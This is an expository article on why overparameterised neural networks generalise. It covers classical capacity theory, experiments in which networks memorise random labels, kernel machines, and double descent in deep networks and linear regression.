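# Why models large enough to memorise their training data can still generalise

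## Why were models with too many parameters expected to fail?

A model generalises when it makes correct predictions about examples it was not trained on. Modern neural networks generalise well, even though many have far more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, enough to memorise every example, including any wrong labels. For decades, statistics courses taught that a model with so many parameters would fit the noise in its training data and then predict badly. That expectation rested partly on theorems and partly on an unproved rule of thumb, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing the two.

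### Models, errors and training

A model is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as "frog". Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network, most of them are weights, which set how strongly each simple unit acts on the units in the next layer. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained one network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the network had about 33 parameters for each image. Such a network is overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training set exactly.

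A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. To predict well, a model needs both a low training error and a small gap. A model that guesses at random between two labels has a gap of zero but still gets half of all examples wrong.

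Engineers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant of it. The share of mistakes changes in jumps as the parameters move, so SGD works on a smooth stand-in, the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. At each step it takes a small random batch B of training examples and shifts all the parameters, written together as θ, a little way in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch:

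θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L_B(θ(old))

The gradient ∇L_B points in the direction in which the batch's loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training often runs for many epochs.

Nothing in this rule stops a large model from fitting its training set perfectly. Weight decay discourages this by adding to the loss a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared parameters, so that a large weight reduces the total loss only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Statisticians call any deliberate restraint of this kind explicit regularisation. The traditional view, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, was that a model with more parameters than examples needs some form of it to generalise.

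### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The most familiar reason for the old expectation comes from problems where the prediction is a number and squared error takes the place of the share of mistakes. Suppose that the quantity to predict is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Imagine collecting many training sets from the same source, fitting a model to each, and recording what each model predicts at one new input x. The predictions will scatter. The distance between their average and the true value f(x) is the bias, and their spread around their own average is the variance. Writing f̂(x) for the prediction, the average squared error splits exactly into three parts:

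E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²] + σ²

that is, squared bias plus variance plus noise. No choice of model gets rid of the noise term.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) uses a curve-fitting example to show how bias and variance produce a U-shaped test error curve. The task is to recover a smooth S-shaped function from n noisy points by adding up p polynomials of rising degree. With very few polynomials, the model cannot form an S whatever the data, so bias dominates the error. Adding polynomials reduces the bias. As p approaches n, the curve has almost enough freedom to pass through every noisy point, so a fresh draw of the noise would produce a very different curve, and variance dominates. Test error therefore falls and then rises as p increases. The practical advice was to look for the minimum, and a network with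 33 parameters per example seemed to be far past it, where test error would be high.

The bias-variance decomposition is an algebraic identity that holds for any method. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) distinguishes it from the bias-variance trade-off, the further claim that variance must rise as bias falls. The identity would force bias and variance to move in opposite directions if total error stayed constant, but total error can change. In classification, where error is the proportion of mistakes, it doesn't even split cleanly into a sum of this kind.

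*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) finds the further claim in statistics as early as 1952 and credits its acceptance in machine learning to a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues, who wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". The claim had real evidence behind it. Researchers had measured U-shaped error curves for splines, and later found them for decision trees and polynomial fits. In linear regression with fixed inputs, variance grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, provided that the data determine a unique solution, which they can't once parameters outnumber examples. The evidence for neural networks was thin even in 1992, when Geman and colleagues found that variance fell among the largest networks they tested. They attributed this to convergence problems, and perhaps to stopping training early, and kept the claim.

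The trade-off can also fail in a method much simpler than a neural network. A k-nearest-neighbour model predicts by averaging the outcomes of the k training examples closest to the new input, and is most flexible when k is 1. Curth simulated such models with 100 training examples and five input features. Raising k from 1 to about 10 made the model less flexible and lowered the variance, as expected, but it also lowered the bias. The single nearest example may lie some way to one side of the new input, while several examples around it can average out to something closer. Textbook derivations tend not to show this because they evaluate predictions at the original training inputs, with only the noise redrawn. Each point is then its own nearest neighbour, so the bias at k = 1 is exactly zero. The error curve was still U-shaped, even more so on new inputs than on the training inputs, but for partly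 different reasons.

### A guarantee for every model at once

Statistical learning theory offers a separate argument. Instead of averaging over hypothetical training sets, it gives a limit that the gap between a model's training error and its true error rate is unlikely to exceed. It assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same fixed source. If a single model is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its training error on n examples is like the result of an opinion poll with n respondents. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this training error differs from the model's true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

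Training breaks the premise, because it chooses the model after looking at the data and tends to choose one that happened to do well on them. The remedy is to require that training error and test error be close for every model in the class simultaneously, which is uniform convergence. If the class has N models, the chance that at least one of them misleads is at most N times the chance for one, or 2N·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all N models at once,

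gap ≤ √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Suppose n is 50,000 and δ is 0.05, so ln(2/δ) is about 3.7. For a class of N = 1,000 models, ln N is about 6.9 and the gap is at most about 0.01. The bound grows slowly because it depends on N only through its logarithm, so even for a billion models it is about 0.016. But a class that can produce every possible two-class labelling of the 50,000 examples needs N = 2^50,000 models. Then ln N is about 34,657 and the bound is 0.59. Even if a model from this class made no training mistakes, the bound would guarantee only that its error rate on fresh examples is at most 59%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because guessing between two labels already gives an error rate of 50%.

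The formula counts every model in the class equally, including those that no training run would produce. Later bounds instead weight models by a prior.

### Capacity, and why it is not the number of parameters

Parameters that vary continuously give infinitely many models, and ln N is then useless. What matters is how many different labellings the class can produce. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis made this precise around 1970. A class of two-label models H shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m ways of labelling those points, some model in H produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter:

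VCdim(H) = max { m : H produces all 2^m labellings of some set of m points }

Straight lines in a plane, with one label on each side, can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

If d is the VC dimension, the guaranteed gap is of the order of √((d + ln(1/δ))/n). Sterkenburg (2026) sets out the underlying theorem in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*: for two-label problems, a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. But a finite d can still be too large for the bound to be useful. This happens once d reaches n, as it does for any network that can fit every possible labelling of its n training inputs.

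Rademacher complexity measures the same flexibility on a scale, and it uses the actual inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Toss a fair coin for each input to get a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model in the class that agrees best with the tosses, and average its agreement over many rounds of tossing:

R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

With outputs of +1 and −1, a single fixed model scores 0 because it matches half the coin tosses on average. A class of models that can match every sequence of tosses scores 1. Up to constant factors, this score bounds the generalisation gap, so a low score implies a small gap, but a score near 1 doesn't rule out a large one. Zhang and colleagues later ran a very similar test on real networks by training them on random labels.

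VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both measure capacity, which is how easily a class of models fits arbitrary labels. For many kinds of network, VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and designers used the parameter count to judge capacity. Sterkenburg cites the 1989 paper in which Yann LeCun and colleagues presented convolutional networks for reading handwritten digits. Their stated principle was to cut the number of free parameters as far as possible without weakening the network too much, reasoning that this reduced the VC dimension.

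The number of parameters doesn't always limit a model's capacity. For example, one family of models labels a number x by the sign of sin(αx), where α is the only parameter. If the points are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, the decimal digits of α/π can encode any choice of labels, one digit per point. This works for any number of points, so the family has infinite VC dimension. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) gives a smooth function with a single real parameter that can approximate any data set, including sounds and images, as closely as desired, because a real number has infinitely many digits in which to encode the data.

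A class with many parameters can also have low capacity. For linear models whose weight vectors have length at most B, the usual bound on Rademacher complexity is B/√n times the typical length of an input, and the number of weights does not appear in it. This justified weight decay in theory, since limiting the size of the weights could replace limiting their number. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a similar but general method, which orders classes by capacity and picks the model with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its class. Classical theory therefore predicted failure most strongly for a large, unregularised model that fitted its training data exactly.

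The bound on B gives no reason to think that small weights are good in themselves, because capacity depends on how much a class contains, not on which functions it contains. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that adding one arbitrary fixed function to every model in a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged. The class of weight vectors within distance B of an arbitrary point far from zero therefore has the same guarantee as the class within distance B of zero.

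### Many exact fits and no neutral way to choose

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. Interpolation looked like the clearest sign of overfitting, and when labels are noisy it does rule out a small gap between training error and error on fresh examples. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong in a way no model could predict. Then even the best possible model errs on a tenth of fresh examples, so a model with zero training error has a gap of at least 0.1, however large the training set (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*).

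An overparameterised model typically has infinitely many ways to interpolate. The smallest case has two parameters and one training example. Let the model predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the example have input (1, 2) and target 5. An exact fit requires

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

and both (5, 0) and (1, 2) satisfy it, as does every other point on a line. Their training error is the same. On a new input (2, 1), however, the weights (5, 0) predict 10 and the weights (1, 2) predict 4, and the training data cannot settle which is better. One way to choose is to take the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. Every exact fit has the form (5 − 2t, t), with sum of squares 5t² − 20t + 25, which is smallest at t = 2. That gives (1, 2), with a sum of 5, against 25 for (5, 0). In linear models, SGD that starts from zero arrives at this same solution without any instruction to do so,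 as Lavie and colleagues note.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that some such preference is unavoidable, and Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of this by counting. Suppose a function f takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number from 0 to 18. We know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and we want to predict f(0). The function can take any of 19 values at each of the other 16 inputs, so 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the data. Each possible value of f(0) occurs in 19^15 of them. Averaged over all the functions that fit, any rule for predicting f(0) is therefore right one time in 19, as often as a random guess.

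Given f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, most people would predict f(0) = 0, because f(x) = x fits all three observations. But the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking remainders after division by 19, fits them equally well and gives f(0) = 9. Capacity doesn't favour the straight line either, because the line belongs to a class of 361 linear functions and the cubic belongs to a class of 361 cubics that share its two leading terms. Calling the class of cubics contrived only restates the preference for the straight line, and without that preference the two cases are formally symmetrical. Past experience doesn't settle the matter, because learning from earlier problems which preference to adopt is another learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

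The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It averages over every possible function, and nearly all of those lack the patterns found in real data such as photographs and sentences. A learner that beats chance must therefore have an inductive bias, which is a preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well, and that bias must suit the data. An overparameterised network that predicts well must have such a bias, though the theorem doesn't show where it comes from.

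### What the classical theory leaves open

Every bound above is an upper limit, so a guarantee that the gap is at most 0.59 is compatible with an actual gap of 0.02. Neal points out that proving large models fail would require a lower limit for the cases met in practice, and nobody had supplied one. The "only if" half of the VC theorem is easy to mistake for such a limit. It shows that finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data. When the dimension is infinite, the guarantee fails for some source, but that source need not look anything like a collection of photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a simple class is the condition for having a guarantee of success, but that success is still possible without that guarantee, for instance when a complex class happens to match a restricted family of problems.

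Outside two-label classification, a method can learn successfully even when uniform convergence fails. Ebtekar and colleagues list explicit constructions where this happens, including ordinary linear regression with a very large number of inputs.

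## What happens when networks are trained on random labels?

Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels to test whether large networks have low capacity in practice. A network with 33 parameters per example might, if training never reaches most of the functions its weights could express, and the classical bounds could then explain its success. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

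Earlier experiments had suggested that a network's size was a poor guide to its capacity. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with a single hidden layer and no explicit regularisation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet test error kept falling as they added more. The same happened on a smaller data set in which they had randomised 5% of the labels. They suggested that training itself favoured solutions of low complexity, perhaps low norm. The random choice of batches was probably not the cause, because an optimiser that used the whole training set at each step gave almost identical results.

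### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues copied the training set and gave each image in the copy a label drawn at random from the list of classes. They then trained the same network in the same way on both sets. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that the true label has to be one of the options in the draw. If a picture of a dog could get any label except "dog", the label would still carry some information about the picture. If every class is equally likely, the label carries none, and a network can fit the labels only by memorising them.

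On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. They also trained fully connected networks, which have no such structure. For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, they used the full-sized Inception V3. Besides fully random labels, they tried four other kinds of corruption:

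- partly random labels, where each label has a probability p of being redrawn at random;
- shuffled pixels, with one fixed rearrangement for every training and test image;
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image;
- Gaussian noise in place of the images, with the same mean and variance as the real pixels.

The learning rate, its schedule and the other settings stayed the same as for the true labels. Without explicit regularisation, every network in the table below reached 100% training accuracy on the true CIFAR-10 labels. Guessing among the ten classes gives 10% test accuracy.

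| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

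On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images of pure noise. They began to converge sooner on random pixels than on random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks memorised those labels but also learned from the remaining signal, so they fitted the whole training set while test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels approached 100%.

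Memorising random labels took longer than learning the true ones, but only by a small factor. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, counted how many passes through the data a convolutional network needed to reach 95% training accuracy. Their fitted curves give about 12 passes for the full CIFAR-10 set with true labels and about 36 with random labels. The network needed more passes to memorise fewer random labels, about 59 for a sixteenth of the data. If it stored each label separately, the number of passes should not depend on how many other images there were. The cause is unknown, but it can't be structure that photographs share, because the effect also appeared with random pixels.

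Attri and Guth also trained 20 networks on each kind of data, starting from different random weights. The networks trained on true labels made similar predictions for unseen images. Those trained on random labels made similar predictions for the training images, but their predictions for unseen images became more confident and less alike as training went on.

Even so, networks pick up some structure from randomly labelled images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, showed that the first layer's weights line up with the directions in which small patches of the images vary most. Networks first trained on random labels then learned a second set of images faster in some set-ups and more slowly in others. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*,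 found that when only some of the labels are random, the hidden layers also keep recoverable information about the true classes.

### Turning the regularisers on and off

Engineers usually train networks with some explicit regularisation, which may be what stops them from memorising real data. Zhang and colleagues tested three common methods: weight decay, data augmentation and dropout. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as randomly cropped or recoloured ones. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step.

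On CIFAR-10 with true labels, the small Inception network's test accuracy was 85.75% with no regulariser, 86.03% with weight decay, 89.31% with random cropping and 89.05% with both. The differences were larger on ImageNet, where Inception V3 scored 59.80% with no regulariser, 67.18% with only weight decay, 72.95% with only data augmentation and 77.84% with weight decay, data augmentation and dropout.

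The regularisers mostly failed to prevent memorisation. With weight decay at its default strength, the small Inception network still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels, though AlexNet failed to converge. With random cropping, Inception fitted 99.93% of these labels after longer training with one setting changed. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay.

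Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error. It isn't necessary in the sense that networks without it still predict far better than chance, although removing all three regularisers on ImageNet raised the test error from about 22% to about 40%. It isn't sufficient because a network can memorise random labels even with a regulariser switched on. This applies to regularisers at the strengths engineers normally use, since a heavy enough penalty on the weights would prevent any network from fitting anything.

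The paper also describes all the unregularised models as generalising very well, but the fully connected network with three hidden layers had a generalisation gap of nearly 48 percentage points on true labels. This network had slightly more parameters than the small Inception network and memorised random labels just as completely, yet its test accuracy on true labels was 33 percentage points lower. On CIFAR-10, the choice of architecture mattered far more than any regulariser.

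More recently, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation in networks that were learning true labels. Each training image also had a random label, and an extra output layer was trained to predict the random label. The accuracy of this layer, a practical stand-in for Rademacher complexity, indicates how much detail about individual images the rest of the network retains. In a convolutional network, weight decay and dropout both lowered this accuracy, so they reduce memorisation even if they don't prevent it. Penalising memorisation directly did not reliably improve predictions. It raised one network's test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, but lowered another's on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

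### How few parameters memorisation needs

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers and only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. The network computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

The weight vector a, which has d entries, turns each input x into a single number, a·x. We choose a so that these numbers all differ, and sort the inputs by them. We then place the first threshold b₁ just below the first number, b₂ between the first and second, and so on, so that unit j outputs zero for every input before the j-th. Only w₁ affects the network's output for the first input, so we can set w₁ to make that output correct. We can then set w₂ to correct the output for the second input without changing the first, and continue until all n outputs are correct.

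Suppose three inputs give the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the target outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The first input requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6, and the third then gives w₃ = 10.

The CIFAR-10 images, as cropped for the experiment, have 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so d is 2,352. With the ten classes coded as numbers, 102,352 weights are enough to fit any labelling of the 50,000 training images, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments show that SGD finds weights that fit random labels in networks that engineers use.

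### What the experiment rules out

The two CIFAR-10 runs of the small Inception network used the same architecture, images, optimiser and settings, and differed only in their labels. The generalisation gap was about 14 points with the true labels and about 90 with random labels. Any bound on the gap that depends only on what the runs shared must give the same value for both. That value must be at least about 90 points to be correct for random labels, so the bound can't guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels or explain why the gap was smaller.

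This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension, which depends only on the class of models, and on the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, which depends only on the class and the images. It also rules out uniform stability, which limits how much the loss on any input can change when one training example is replaced. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) had used uniform stability to bound the gap for networks trained by SGD for a limited number of steps. But the definition requires the limit to hold for every training set, including randomly labelled ones. Hardt and Recht also co-wrote the random-label paper, which concludes that networks trained for many passes are not uniformly stable.

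One reply is to count only the functions that training can reach, which Zhang and colleagues call the effective capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this doesn't fix the classical account. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error would be close to test error for all of them. With random labels the test error is about 90%, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was zero. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) state the result more bluntly in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, writing that we may learn "nothing at all" about a network's performance on new examples from its training performance.

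The argument does not apply to measures that depend on the labels, directly or through the trained weights. The two runs end with different weights, so they can differ in the norm of those weights and in the margin, which is how strongly a network favours the correct label over the alternatives. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that margin bounds calculated from the data remain possible. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) proposes a version of stability that also depends on the data. However, a measure must not only differ between true and random labels but also predict which of two networks trained on real data will do better.

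### The same puzzle in kernel machines

Kernel machines are a much simpler method, and they show similar behaviour. A kernel machine compares a new input x with each training input xᵢ, using a fixed similarity function K, and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Training adjusts only the weights αᵢ, one for each training example, so fitting n examples exactly means solving n linear equations in n unknowns. The resulting function f has the smallest norm of all functions that fit the examples exactly.

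Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, found that kernel machines that fitted their training data exactly performed at or near their best on test data from six real datasets. They compared two similarity functions: the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), which has a sharp peak where the inputs x and z coincide, and the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), which is smooth there. The table gives the number of passes through the training data each needed to classify all of it correctly.

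| Data | Laplacian, true labels | Laplacian, random labels | Gaussian, true labels | Gaussian, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

Fitting random labels was almost as easy with the Laplacian kernel as it is with neural networks, but far harder with the Gaussian kernel. The two kernels still had very similar test accuracy when trained on true labels, and this remained so when Belkin and colleagues added label noise. How easily a method memorises noise is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts.

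The norm of the solution doesn't explain the results either. Belkin and colleagues proved that with noisy labels and a smooth kernel, the norm of a function that fits the training set by a fixed margin grows almost exponentially with the amount of data. Bounds that rise with the norm then become vacuous. In one artificial data set, adding 1% label noise increased the norm more than tenfold, while test error stayed at about 1%, the lowest possible. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that filtering the images before training raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

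Kernel machines can fit their training data exactly and still predict well, and they have no stack of trained layers, so depth isn't necessary for this. Gaussian processes, their probabilistic relatives, can also fit noisy labels and generalise. An explanation of kernel machines may not be enough for deep networks, which change their internal features during training. Belkin, who had argued that kernels were the place to start, wrote in *Fit without fear* (2021) that "the jury is still out" on whether they could give a conclusive account.

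*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) republished the experiments with a survey of later work. By then researchers had derived tighter bounds and studied the implicit bias of training, but Zhang and colleagues still saw no full mathematical explanation. In the accompanying *Technical Perspective*, Sanjeev Arora noted that several new measures of a trained network's complexity had seemed to track generalisation, but that a later, more extensive study had found only a weak correlation.

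## Why can test error fall again as models keep growing?

The textbook U-shaped curve of test error against model size usually stops at about the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training set exactly. Test error often falls a second time as models grow past that size, so the full curve has two descents with a peak between them, near the threshold. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this shape double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and proposed it as a general pattern, with the old U as its left-hand part.

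A clear case is a two-layer model trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. Its first layer computes N fixed, random wave-like functions of the image. Training sets only the N output weights, by least squares, and takes the minimum-norm solution when N is larger than the number of images. As N grew, test error fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. As N grows without limit, the model approaches a kernel machine, which did better than the model at any finite N.

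A fully connected network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits, gave a similar curve. It had to fit ten outputs for each image, so its threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the norm of the solution. A model with more features has more exact fits to choose from, and the one with the smallest norm tends to be a smoother function. In the digit model, the norm peaked at the threshold and fell after it. In a toy example with ten data points on a line, an exact fit built from 40 random features had a scaled norm of about 695, while one built from 4,000 had a norm of about 159 and looked much smoother. Smoothness helps only if the true relationship is also smooth, which seems to hold for the data they tried.

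### Deep networks, longer training and more data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same curve in networks closer to those engineers use. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, at a range of widths up to the standard one, for 4,000 epochs each. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks, and transformers (the design behind most language models) for translation. In some runs they replaced a fixed share of the training labels with random wrong ones. The table shows where they found a peak.

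| Data | Network | Wrong labels added | Peak as the network grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| German–English translation | Transformer | none | yes | no |

With clean CIFAR-10 labels, the ResNet's test error only levelled off near the threshold, but this plateau became a peak as the share of wrong labels rose. Nakkiran and colleagues think noise has this effect because it makes the labels harder for the network to match, and that other kinds of difficulty would do the same. The peaks on clean CIFAR-100 and translation data fit this view. The optimiser also matters. On clean CIFAR-10 labels without data augmentation, the five-layer network had a peak when trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD,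 but not with SGD itself.

The last column of the table is about a single network during training. Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so it can cross the threshold without changing size. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. The test error of medium-sized ones, which only just reached zero training error, fell and then rose, so it was best to stop training them early. The test error of the smallest ones kept falling.

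In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. Between then and about epoch 7,000, it also learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. After that, its test loss fell again. The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs and fitted both groups of images about as closely, but their test loss never fell a second time. Even the smallest had about 3.7 million weights, or 73 per image, so a large surplus of parameters and a close fit are not enough to produce a second fall.

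One explanation of the peak in test error during training is that a model learns some things faster than others. The error from each follows its own U-shaped curve over time, and the sum of several such curves can have two dips. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) credits this explanation to Heckel and Yilmaz.

More training data can also make a model worse. For some sizes of transformer, Nakkiran and colleagues got a higher test loss from 18,000 sentences than from 4,000. Fitting a larger training set takes a larger model, so the peak in test error moves towards larger models and can reach a model that was well past it with less data. Over a range of widths, five-layer networks did no better on CIFAR-10 when trained on four times as many images.

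They cover all these cases with a single hypothesis. The effective model complexity of a training procedure T is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = max { n : the average training error of T on n examples is at most ε }

Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with an average error of at most ε. They hypothesise that if this number is well below or well above the actual number of examples, any change that raises it should lower test error. If the two are close, the change may raise test error. Unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, this measure depends on the true labels and the training procedure, because wrong labels and data augmentation both move the peak in test error. However, the hypothesis is hard to refute because, as Nakkiran and colleagues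 acknowledge, they have no principled reason for setting ε to 0.1 and can't yet specify how close the two numbers must be for the change to do harm.

### Why the peak comes at the threshold

The same peak occurs in linear regression, where the cause is easier to see. Suppose a model has two parameters and two training examples, just enough parameters to fit both. The inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the true weights are (1, 1), so the correct targets are 2 and 2.1. If noise raises the second target to 2.2, the only weights that fit both examples are (0, 2). An error of 0.1 in one target moves each weight by 1. The two inputs are almost the same, so only a large change in the weights can make their predictions differ by the extra 0.1.

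If we add a third feature unrelated to the target, with the value 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The minimum-norm one is about (1.00, 1.05, −0.05), close to the true weights. The third feature makes the inputs easy to tell apart, so small changes in the weights can fit the noise.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated what happens on average when the numbers of parameters and examples are both very large. The features are unstructured, meaning that they are independent of each other and all have variance 1. The target is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance s. The signal strength r is the sum of the squares of the true weights, and γ is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For the minimum-norm solution,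 the excess error, which is the squared error on top of the unavoidable s, approaches

s·γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

r·(1 − 1/γ) + s/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

Below the threshold, bias is zero, so all the excess error is variance. Least squares divides the noise in each direction by how far the training inputs spread in that direction. As γ approaches 1, the inputs hardly spread at all in some directions, so the variance grows without limit. Above the threshold, variance falls again because the minimum-norm solution can share the same fit among more, smaller weights.

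The other term above the threshold, r·(1 − 1/γ), is bias. The minimum-norm solution is always a weighted sum of the n training inputs. It therefore lies in an n-dimensional part of a p-dimensional space, where p is the number of parameters, and on average captures only n/p, or 1/γ, of the signal. With r = 5 and s = 1, the formulas give:

| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
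| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The formulas also show that more data can hurt. With 1,000 features, increasing the number of examples from 500 (γ = 2) to 909 (γ = 1.1) raises the excess error from 3.5 to about 10.5. With 2,000 examples (γ = 0.5), the excess error is 1.

Test error in this model peaks and then falls again, but it is not lowest at the largest size. After the peak, the excess error falls to just under 3.5 at γ of about 1.8, then climbs back towards 5, the error from predicting zero every time. The lowest errors overall are at small γ. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal, the error keeps falling after the peak but never drops below that of predicting zero. The test error of wide neural networks trained on noisy labels can also rise again after the second descent, even when only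 20% of the labels are wrong.

### When the largest model is the best one

Small models do well in this example because they already contain every feature that affects the target. Real models usually lack some, so Hastie and colleagues studied regressions that use only some of the relevant features. The missing features act as extra noise. Adding features can supply part of what was missing, which can reduce both bias and variance.

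How much this helps depends on how quickly new features capture the remaining signal. Suppose the share of the signal still missing is 1/(1 + γ), again with r = 5 and s = 1. By their formula, every model with γ below 1 does worse than predicting zero. The excess error is lowest, at about 4.6, when γ is about 5, well past the threshold. It then rises slowly, because the bias from spreading the weights over so many features outweighs what the newest ones contribute.

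The largest model performs best if each new feature gives more information about the same few causes. In another of their examples, the target depends on 20 hidden factors, and each feature measures those factors with some noise. Averaging many features cancels the noise, much as averaging many imprecise thermometers in a room gives an accurate temperature. The test error then keeps falling beyond the threshold and is lowest as γ approaches infinity. The hidden factors also make the inputs vary most in the directions that matter for the target, and the minimum-norm solution fits those directions most readily.

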